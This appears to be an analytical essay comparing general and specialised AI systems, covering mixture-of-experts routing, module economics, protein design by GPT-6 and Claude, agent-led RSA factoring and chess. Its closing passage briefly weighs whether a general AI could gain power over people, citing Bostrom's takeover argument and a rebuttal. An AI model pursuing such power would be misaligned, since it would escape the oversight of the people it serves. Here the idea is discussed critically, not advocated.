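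Another commenter pointed out that a system could be very good at making specialised modules but terrible at deciding which ones to make. Building modules can also take a lot of resources, and blind search would be far too slow for all but the shortest ones. The system therefore also needs knowledge, either of the domain or of how earlier modules worked.

On this view, the most important part of step 6 is the ability to build modules. A general AI needn't start with a module for every domain, and its general part can be slow, provided it can make faster parts when they are worth building. If a module takes an hour to build and saves ten seconds on each problem, it will have saved as much time as it took to build after 360 problems. For a problem that comes up only once, the system would do better to solve it slowly than to build a module.

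## What engineers gain and lose by building modules

In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who helped to create the General Problem Solver, explained the appeal of modules with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and the telephone often interrupts them. Each time, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When interrupted, Hora loses only the assembly in progress.

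Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption at each part. Simon estimated Hora's advantage from three ratios:

- Hora has to finish 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus has to finish only one.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average and costs Hora about five, which is 20 times less.
- Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without an interruption about 43 times in a million (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Hora gets through ten parts about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰), which is about 21,000 times as often.

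Hora's advantage is then 20 × 21,000 ÷ 111, or about 3,800, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

This answer is about twice the true one. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, explains that Simon should have counted the work lost per finished assembly, not per interruption. Let Sₖ be the expected number of steps needed to assemble k parts. Adding the last part takes 1/0.99 tries on average, and each try requires the other k − 1 parts to be in place, so

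Sₖ = (1 + Sₖ₋₁) ÷ 0.99, which gives Sₖ = 100 × (0.99⁻ᵏ − 1)

Tempus needs S₁₀₀₀, or 2,316,257 steps, for each watch. Hora needs 111 × S₁₀, or about 1,174 steps, and is therefore 1,973 times faster.

The modular method is faster only when interruptions are frequent enough. Without interruptions, Tempus would need 1,000 steps and Hora 1,110, because Hora also has to join the subassemblies. With one interruption per 10,000 parts, the same formula gives 1,052 steps for Tempus and 1,111 for Hora, so the modular method is still slightly slower.

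Hora's modules save work only while he is building the watch, but a module in an AI system can also save resources every time it runs.

### Running only part of a model

Many large language models use a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary model, every token goes through the same large block of calculations in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller blocks instead, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard procedure:

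1. The router gives each expert i a score hᵢ for the token.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by dividing e^(hᵢ) by the sum of these values for all the experts.
3. It keeps the k experts with the largest weights. The others don't run.
4. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

For example, if four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, only the first two run. The router learns to score experts during training, and no one specifies what each expert is for.

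Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and its router picks eight per layer, which allows about 1.4 trillion different sets of eight in each layer. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), the model uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a much larger model, which uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, or about 5 per cent. At roughly two operations per parameter, that is 84 billion operations per token, compared with 1.6 trillion if it used every parameter.

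This comparison favours the design, because a model that used all 816 billion parameters for every token might give better answers. Comparing the quality that models reach with the same amount of training is fairer. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token and outperformed ordinary models trained with six to seven times as much computation.

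The design saves computation but not memory. Any token might need any expert, so all the parameters have to stay loaded. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that these models are also harder to run efficiently, because they access memory irregularly and some experts can become bottlenecks.

### Whether the experts divide the work by subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that three models relied heavily on small groups of experts in every field tested, rather than using one expert for medicine and another for law. The test questions covered 57 subjects grouped into nine fields. In the layers the paper describes in detail, two to five experts received between 30 and 70 per cent of the total weight. These experts tended to handle question words and common words such as "the", while technical terms went to many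 different experts.

When Wang and colleagues blocked the busy group of experts in a single layer of one model, the model's share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking other experts. They also recorded the router's choices mainly at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions often end the same way whatever the subject, so this may have made the subjects look more alike than they are.

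Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router choose a given expert. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted its selection. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that responds to something specific, such as anatomical terms. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert with a single subject and about 17 for features chosen at random. So each expert handles a mixture of narrow topics that are only somewhat more related than a random selection.

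Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that individual neurons inside the experts specialise by subject. They fed six models text from areas such as mathematics, medicine and computer code, and identified the 6.25 per cent of neurons that contributed most in each area. Two samples from the same area shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different areas. The neurons for each area were spread over experts that also served other areas, though the router more often selected the experts that held more of them.

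The experts in these models therefore do not each specialise in a subject. The models get much of the efficiency of specialised parts without dividing the work in a way people would recognise.

### Interference between tasks

Lasy and colleagues suggest that mixing unrelated topics in one expert may be useful. Such topics rarely come up together, so they seldom interfere with each other.

Interference can also happen during training, through negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues give two causes: the tasks compete for limited capacity, or they pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Suppose a system has one adjustable number. Task A works best when it is 1, task B works best when it is −1, and each task's error is the square of the distance from its best value. The best compromise is 0, which gives an error of 1 on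 each task, whereas two separate modules could each use their own best value and have no error.

But a single system can avoid the compromise too, if it can identify the task and has room for both settings. Zhou and colleagues found low overlap between areas, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test whether the low overlap reduces interference. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to fold proteins worse than a specialist does, but they make an exception for a system that develops specialised parts internally. They also note that tasks with a shared structure can help each other, and separate modules would lose that benefit.

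### Speed, exactness and testing

Smaller systems can also respond faster. Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons that contributed least across all the areas they studied. With three-quarters of the neurons left, the models kept 91 to 98 per cent of their original performance on average. Removing half the neurons cut memory use by 36 to 43 per cent and let the models process batches of prompts 17 to 39 per cent faster. The speed didn't double, presumably because other work, such as attention, also takes time.

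Exactness matters most when one program has to read another's output, since a misplaced bracket can make a request fail. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, cites xLAM-2-8B, a Salesforce model with eight billion parameters that was better at calling tools than the much larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. For arithmetic and fixed rules, an ordinary program is even more reliable. A model can write that program itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

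A narrow module can also be much easier to test. A module that multiplies two eight-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens.

### What modules cost

A system with several modules can send a problem to the wrong one. Suppose it picks the right module 95 per cent of the time, and the right module succeeds on 98 per cent of problems while a wrong one succeeds on 50 per cent. The system then succeeds 95.6 per cent of the time, so a general model with a 96 per cent success rate would be slightly better.

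Routers are still imperfect. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) quotes Varun Talwar of Tetrate, which sells software that chooses a model for each request. Talwar admitted that Tetrate isn't yet "fully there" in knowing which model suits which task.

Information can also get lost between modules. Marshall reports that Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheap model to select relevant background material, then sends the prompt to a larger model. This saves money, but if the cheap model leaves out a fact that matters, the larger one never receives it.

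Modules also need upkeep, because engineers adapt each part to the parts around it. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose companies had replaced the model in a working application during the past year, 70 per cent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13 per cent said it took almost no effort. For 45 per cent, the company had to rework the application because performance dropped, or went back to the old model. The survey shows how hard it is to replace one part of a system, but it covered models of all kinds and didn't compare specialised modules with general ones.

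The most serious difficulty with modules is solving problems that cross domains. Suppose one module plans a hospital's operations to keep waiting times short, and another plans staff shifts to keep costs low. Each plan may be excellent by itself, but the two won't work together if the only heart surgeon is off duty on the day of the heart operations.

Simon hoped that most complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning the connections between their parts matter much less than those within them. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, finds this a little optimistic because the effects of connections between parts are hard to predict. Saltzer adds that the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible but wrong ones.

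### General and specialised chips

The history of computer chips supports both general and specialised designs. In the 1970s, video games such as Breakout had their own custom circuits. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a LessWrong post, points out that nearly every device, from microwave ovens to toothbrushes, now has a general-purpose chip that runs a program. The post predicts that AI will develop the same way, towards one general design that can pursue any goal.

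A computer engineer objected in the comments that general-purpose chips won because they are cheap and extremely reliable, so a few unnecessary computations do no harm. AI is less reliable, and the engineer thought a system that reasons freely over time would be hard to debug. The post's author replied that programs are often easier to get right than complex circuits, and expected the same of general AI.

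The toothbrush still contains a specialised part, its program. Manufacturers moved the specialisation from the circuit to the software, where it is cheaper to change.

Specialised hardware came back for heavy computation. Graphics processors do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which suits both video games and neural networks. Google designed a more specialised chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, specifically for neural networks. In 2017 its engineers reported that the first version ran trained networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as ordinary processors and graphics processors of the time, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

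An electric toothbrush does so little computing that an inefficient chip makes almost no difference, but a data centre repeats the same operations trillions of times, so inefficiency adds up. AI chips specialise in a kind of arithmetic, and the same chip can run a model for medicine or for law. Their success therefore doesn't show that an AI system needs a separate module for each subject.

### Small models inside agents

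The NVIDIA researchers argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools, should mostly use small language models. They call a model small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about ten billion parameters. Much of an agent's work is repetitive, such as extracting dates from documents or filling in forms. They cite estimates that running a model with seven billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

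One proposal is to record the requests an agent sends to its large model, remove private data, and sort the requests into recurring tasks. Developers can then fine-tune a small model for each task, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which takes a few hours on graphics processors. The large model handles the remaining requests. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases.

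The NVIDIA researchers estimate that small models could handle about 40, 60 and 70 per cent of the requests in three open-source agents. They based these figures on their judgement of what each agent does, not on tests with the models replaced. The savings could be smaller than these percentages, because the remaining requests may be the long, difficult ones. If those make up 80 per cent of the bill, moving all the others to small models saves at most 20 per cent.

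NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells the chips that run AI models, and the paper cites NVIDIA's own small models and its software for running them as evidence. But large models need its chips too, so its interest doesn't clearly favour small ones.

The best reply is economies of scale, which the researchers discuss themselves. A large model that serves many customers can stay busy all day, while a specialised one may often sit idle. A specialised model that is 20 times cheaper at full load but busy only 5 per cent of the time costs as much per answer as a large model that is always busy. The researchers accept that the outcome depends on the case and that "the jury is still out".

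Companies have had mixed results with small, fine-tuned models. According to Marshall, PayPal tried fine-tuning a smaller, faster model for its shopping agent, but accuracy didn't improve enough. It later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses small tuned models for routine tasks like pairing freelancers with jobs, and keeps larger ones for open-ended requests. So small models seem most useful for frequent tasks that rarely change.

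### How many uses repay the cost

How often a task must come up before a module is worth building depends on three quantities. If B is the cost of building the module, g is the general system's cost per use and m is the module's cost per use, then

number of uses needed = B ÷ (g − m)

Marshall gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 cents. Suppose a specialised model can handle the same request for a twentieth of that, or 0.18 cents, and an engineer needs two weeks to build and test it, which costs $10,000. Each use saves 3.42 cents, so the module pays for itself after about 292,000 uses.

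Upkeep can matter more than the original cost. If the module needs another $10,000 of work every year, the result depends on how busy it is:

| Uses per day | Yearly saving before upkeep | Yearly saving after upkeep | Time to repay the $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $6,200 | −$3,800 | Never |
| 1,000 | $12,500 | $2,500 | About 4 years |
| 10,000 | $124,800 | $114,800 | About 32 days |

Mistakes can also cancel the saving. If the module fails on one more request in 100 than the general model, and each failure costs $2 to fix, the saving falls to 1.42 cents per use. The module then needs about 704,000 uses to pay for itself, even without upkeep. If it fails on two more requests in 100, it costs more than it saves.

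Engineers should also compare the module with the cheapest general model that does the job well enough. If that model costs half a cent per request, the module saves only 0.32 cents per request and needs more than three million uses to recover the cost of building it. General models also keep getting cheaper. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less than the version it replaced, so a module that was worth building last year may not be worth keeping.

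AI can also make modules cheaper to build. If a general AI could build and test the same module for $100, the module would pay for itself after about 2,900 uses, or six days at 500 uses a day, not counting upkeep.

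## General and specialised AI systems compared

A specialised module is worth building only if it stays better or cheaper than general systems for long enough to repay its cost. Researchers disagree about how long that advantage is likely to last. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Systems that build in researchers' knowledge of a subject do better at first, but they eventually stop improving, and methods based on large amounts of search or learning overtake them.

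One of Sutton's examples is a speech-recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some teams gave their systems knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical systems that did far more computation beat theirs.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, predict that specialised AI systems will stay ahead of general ones. They borrow the argument from biology that a generalist organism has traits suited to many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They expect competition to favour specialists in AI too, because users will replace models that are too costly or inaccurate for their work with ones that fit it better.

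### Whether the two predictions conflict

Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with Sutton. In their view, as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about a domain to build a system for it, such as one that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still benefit from working only on that domain.

The two positions are consistent, because Sutton's lesson is about methods, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Sutton's first example is the 1997 victory over Kasparov, which came from massive search on hardware built only to play chess. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, is a clearer case. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost six. DeepMind used the same learning method to master Go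 and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each game.

This shows that the bitter lesson does not rule out successful specialised systems, but not that they will stay ahead of general ones. To show that, Goldfeder and colleagues must also assume that computation used on one domain helps that domain more than the same computation spread over many. The assumption is plausible when budgets are equal, but they seldom are. A company can spend far more on a general model because customers in every field help to pay for it.

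According to the model card *ESMC 6B*, training the protein model took 2.37 × 10²³ operations. A general model trained with 10²⁶ operations would match it if one in every 420 of those operations taught the general model as much about proteins as one operation of the specialist's training. Whether that happens depends on how much a model learns about proteins from training on other data, so general arguments about specialisation can't settle the question.

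Knowledge and concentration are also not entirely separate. To train a system only on proteins, someone has to know enough about proteins to decide which measurements to collect, how to represent a protein and what counts as a good prediction.

### Programming contests

OpenAI has tried both approaches in programming contests. In 2024 it built o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. It took its general reasoning model o1, trained it further on programming, and added a strategy for using the 50 submissions that the contest allows for each problem:

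1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem.
2. It also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
3. The system ranked the programs and submitted some from each of the most promising groups in turn.

Under contest conditions, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the median for human contestants. OpenAI estimated that 50 submissions chosen at random would have scored 156, so the strategy for choosing submissions added 57 points.

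The next general model, o3, did much better without it. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 scored about 396 on the same problems, above the roughly 360 required for a gold medal. OpenAI had o3 make 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. On some problems, o3 checked its work without having been programmed to do so, by writing a simple but slow program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster solution.

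This is close to what Sutton predicted. The engineers' strategy helped for one generation of models, and then a model with more training found its own strategy. But OpenAI attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which suits programming because a computer can run a program and test the result. So although o3 could do many things besides programming, its developers hadn't neglected programming. The comparison is therefore good evidence against hand-made strategies but weak evidence against concentrating on a domain.

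General models have since done better. At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI entered a group of general reasoning models, none of them trained specially for the contest, and scored 533 points out of 600, which would have placed sixth among the human contestants. OpenAI hand-built only the parts that chose which programs to submit and connected the models to the contest's software. A month later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main programming contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11.

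### Proteins, from AlphaFold to GPT-Rosalind

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids. Goldfeder and colleagues call it "an archetypal example" of a successful specialist. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

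AlphaFold's designers built in a good deal of knowledge about proteins and geometry. It compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded shape. Part of the network also reflects the rule that the distances between any three points must form a triangle.

Later specialised models needed less knowledge of proteins from engineers. ESMC learned from billions of protein sequences, much as a language model learns from text, and ESMFold2 predicts protein shapes using what ESMC learned. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes the same pattern in an earlier protein model, GPT-4b micro, which improved predictably as the model and its training data grew. These models support Goldfeder and colleagues' reconciliation with Sutton because they still specialised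 in proteins while relying less on engineers' knowledge.

GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI launched in April 2026, is also specialised but far broader than AlphaFold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* describes it as a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery. It can hold a conversation, write code and use scientific tools. At launch, it beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks in a test of laboratory research skills, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

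An updated version builds on the abilities of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the two:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Tokens saved by GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Analysis of genetic data (GeneBench) | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% |
| Help with laboratory experiments (LabWorkBench) | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% |

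The specialised model is ahead on all three tests, though OpenAI designed them. On GeneBench its accuracy is only slightly higher, but it uses about 35 per cent fewer tokens for each correct answer, a saving one would expect from a specialised module. However, the general model used for comparison changed from GPT-5.4 at the launch to GPT-5.5 at the update, and the figures above don't include GPT-6.

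### What GPT-6 did, and what the specialists did

In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether its general GPT-6 models could design new proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five target proteins in a laboratory test. The usual summary is that about 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, but specialised models did part of the work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, names them. The process had five stages:

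1. Researchers supplied the three-dimensional structure of each target and marked the place where the new protein should attach.
2. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that produced shapes for small proteins that might fit there.
3. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, chose a sequence of amino acids for each shape.
4. Two more specialised models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, helped to select the most promising candidates.
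5. Onava, a partner company, made 322 of the proteins and tested them.

Of the 322 proteins, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets. Eighteen of the 35 bound IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA.

The 10.9 per cent is therefore the success rate of a mixed system. The general model replaced a specialist at the second stage, where designers would normally use a program such as RFdiffusion. We can't judge the general model's shapes from the success rate alone, because SolubleMPNN and the two filters might have made up for mediocre ones. One could test this by putting shapes from RFdiffusion through the same later stages and comparing the results.

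凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares GPT-6's experimental success rate with the 19 per cent in RFdiffusion's original 2023 paper. The two tests shared only some targets. RFdiffusion's developers also had older tools for choosing candidates, so RFdiffusion's lead might be larger if both tests used the same tools.

In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 took over the third stage and wrote the sequences itself. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) reports that 75 of 88 proteins bound to MDM2, 26 of 42 to VEGF-A and eight of 59 to PD-1. These rates are mostly much higher than in the first experiment, but the task was easier because GPT-6.2 started from small proteins already known to bind.

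OpenAI also compared its models with specialists on a computer, without making any proteins. These are some of the results that Faisal and oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) report:

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Designing a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
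| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting a shape from a sequence (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The first three rows probably overstate how well the general models compare with specialised ones. The test structures were public, and OpenAI says some scores may partly reflect memorisation. Some of the specialised models were also not the strongest available. AlphaFold 3 scored about 76 per cent on the molecule-fitting test in 2024, well above DiffDock-L, and RFdiffusion has had several successors, including *RFD4-Proteina*, from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA. In its article on GPT-4b micro, OpenAI cautions that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because better scores may not mean better proteins.

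The last row is the most informative. It shows that a large general model was still far behind a specialist at predicting protein shapes from sequences, which was AlphaFold's original task.

### Claude as the user of specialised models

Anthropic instead had its general models run specialised programs at every stage. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two Claude models each worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time to design proteins that bind to 16 targets. Claude read about each target, decided where a protein should attach, installed and ran open-source design programs, and chose 30 designs per target. One of these programs, SolubleMPNN, generated about 86 per cent of the sequences.

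Two independent laboratories then made and tested the designs. One target gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27 per cent) bound, and the designs that Claude had ranked first bound 49 per cent of the time. For a target called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with nine of 245 in an earlier public competition.

The 27 per cent is much higher than OpenAI's 10.9 per cent, but the targets, laboratories and budgets were different, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether a general AI does better by calling specialised systems or by replacing them.

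Claude also had help from about 16,000 words of instructions. About a third of them were scientific guidance, including which formula to use for ranking the designs. The instructions also told Claude to use ESMFold2 for the ranking. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, gives most of the credit to ESMFold2, which was only a few months old. Drawing on a video by the protein designer Brandon Frenz, Wilke adds that someone using the specialised tools directly could get similar results for under $200, compared with $20,000 for Claude.

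Wilke is right that the specialised models were essential, but the evidence that ESMFold2 explains the result is incomplete. Shanehsazzadeh tested ranking methods in advance on 3,532 older designs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, ESMFold2 scored 0.61, and a combination of ESMFold2 with two other models scored 0.66. It is hard to tell whether an improvement of that size could raise the success rate on RBX1 from 4 to 31 per cent. Repeating Claude's work with the older ranking method would help to settle this. The $200 also leaves out an expert's time, and Frenz has more than ten years' experience. Claude contributed by doing the work of such an expert without supervision.

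General and specialised models may become harder to tell apart. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a language model that handles both ordinary text and protein sequences, and takes on tasks that would otherwise need separate specialised models.

### Factoring large numbers

Much of the internet's encryption has relied on RSA, which anyone could break by factoring a very large number. To measure how hard this is, researchers try to factor a published list of challenge numbers. The record had been 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September 2026 with the company's coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude.

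Specialised software did the factoring. Trying every possible factor of an 896-bit number would take far longer than the age of the universe. The best methods for numbers of this size involve finding two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number. For example, 10² is 100, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 91, and 3² is also 9. So 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), and this gives its factors, 7 and 13. For an 896-bit number, the hard part is finding suitable squares, and mathematicians have spent decades improving the search. By the standard estimate, factoring an 896-bit number this way takes six or seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one.

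The agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines. So the general system rebuilt a specialised program without inventing its method, and left the long computation to that program.

### Chess

Chess engines are an extreme example of cheap, reliable specialised systems. Stockfish is free, runs on a laptop and is rated about 3,600 against other engines. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle website held a chess tournament for general language models, which played without engines. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, roughly that of a casual club player.

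By the usual rating formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. With d = 2,400, that is about one point in a million games. The two ratings come from different groups of players, so the figure is only a rough guide. The tournament is also more than a year old, and general models have improved a great deal since then.

The gap doesn't come from the type of network. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to specialise in chess. They used ten million games, with assessments of the possible moves by Stockfish, a specialised chess engine. The model had 270 million parameters, which is small for a language model. It played without searching ahead and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

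Rosenblat (2026) also uses chess as an example in *When Smaller Models Win*, which argues for small specialised models using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a table of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, it might add one table of 4,096 × 8 and another of 8 × 4,096, whose product is a correction the same size as the original table. That means training about 66,000 parameters instead of 17 million. A developer can then keep one general model and a small add-on for each skill.

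A general AI system can find a good chess move with less computation by running Stockfish than by working out the move on its own. Replacing the engine would save no computation unless the system also had to explain its moves in words, which an engine can't do.

### Supplier invoices

In the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), Rui Yang Teo describes a test of AI agents that investigate errors in supplier invoices. Teo and a co-author tried different combinations of models in the agents on 44 invoices. The most expensive combination resolved 91 per cent without human help, a cheap one resolved 95 per cent, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44.

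All the failures came from checking for duplicate invoices, where five rules applied at once. Teo attributes them to the most capable model hesitating over borderline matches that a simpler model flagged. Another combination kept the strong reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents. This took about 68 per cent more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to clean up the text first.

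The percentages correspond to 40, 42 and 44 invoices. If the expensive and mid-priced combinations were equally reliable, each of the four invoices on which they differed would have been equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same combination one time in eight. The ranking may therefore be due to chance, as Teo partly acknowledges by calling the sample small.

The test compared general models at different prices, none of them specialised in invoices. It suggests that the most capable general model may be a poor choice for routine work, which gives engineers a reason to consider a cheaper component, but it doesn't show that the component should be specialised.

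### Replacing, calling and building specialists

Apart from the invoice test, the comparisons show general systems using specialists in three ways, sometimes within one project:

| What the general system did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Replaced the specialist | o3 overtook o1-ioi, and GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes without RFdiffusion |
| Called the specialist | Claude ran protein-design programs, and OpenAI's protein test used SolubleMPNN, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 |
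| Built or rebuilt the specialist | Agents adapted factoring software to graphics processors, and models wrote programs to plan their moves in ARC-AGI-3 |

General systems have replaced specialists most convincingly in programming contests. Contest problems consist of text and code, which general models already handle well, and automatic tests let developers train them on huge numbers of problems. The specialist's main advantage was a strategy that engineers had written by hand, and Sutton expects such strategies to lose their value first.

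Calling a specialised system makes sense when it has learned from unusual data, such as measured protein structures, or does millions of fast, exact calculations, as a chess engine does. It also helps if the system is free and easy to run. GPT-6.2 may be able to reason about chemistry, but ESMFold2 scores 0.93 at predicting protein structures, so a general system would gain little by predicting them itself.

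Building a specialist is attractive when the method is known, the computation is long, and no existing program suits the machine or the problem. It is safest when the result is easy to check. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, so it doesn't matter whether an AI agent understood every line of the software it changed.

These patterns are suggestive at best, because they come from a few prominent cases, many of which AI companies chose to publicise. The outcome can also change quickly. OpenAI's first protein experiment used SolubleMPNN for the sequences, but in the second GPT-6.2 wrote them itself. GPT-Rosalind doesn't fit the table because it slightly outperformed the general model in OpenAI's comparison.

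### What the comparisons don't control for

None of these comparisons directly tests the central claim of Goldfeder and colleagues. A direct test would be to train two models by the same method and with the same amount of computation, one on proteins alone and the other on proteins and everything else. If the first did better on proteins, that would show that specialising is an advantage in itself. Comparing GPT-6 with RFdiffusion can't show this, because the two differ in size, data, method and age.

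Performance also depends on how much computation a system uses when it runs. In Anthropic's protein study, Claude Mythos Preview had a budget of $50,000 for 14 targets in one set-up and $10,000 per target in another, which is 2.8 times as much per target. Its success rate was 26.7 per cent with the smaller budget and 35.1 per cent with the larger one, though the second set-up also included two extra targets. That difference is about twice the gap between Mythos Preview and the study's other model, Claude Opus 4.8, when both had the smaller budget. A comparison that ignores budgets could therefore lead readers to credit a better design for results that came from extra spending.

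Human work is harder to measure than computation. o1-ioi needed engineers to design its strategy, and Claude needed a long set of instructions that Anthropic had revised over several trial runs. Counting only the computation would understate what both systems required.

Even with complete figures, a cost comparison would depend on how much of the general model's training is included. If biologists had to pay for all of GPT-6's training, it would be far too expensive for designing proteins. But if other customers have already paid for the training, biologists need to consider only the cost of each use, and a general model that is somewhat worse than a specialist may still be the sensible choice.

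## Whether a general AI would dominate human cognition

Step 7 of the argument, that a general AI would dominate human cognition, could mean three things. An AI might do at least as well as people in every cognitive domain given an unlimited budget (dominance at any cost). It might do so while costing no more than people do (dominance at equal cost). Or it might gain power over people.

Power depends on more than cognition. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to the ingenuity of human brains, which suggests that something cleverer could take over that position. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, criticises the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Stockfish, for example, can beat any human at chess but has no power over people. Inferring power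 from ability requires two further premises, that the system has goals that power would serve and that it has an opportunity to pursue them, and the first six steps supply neither.

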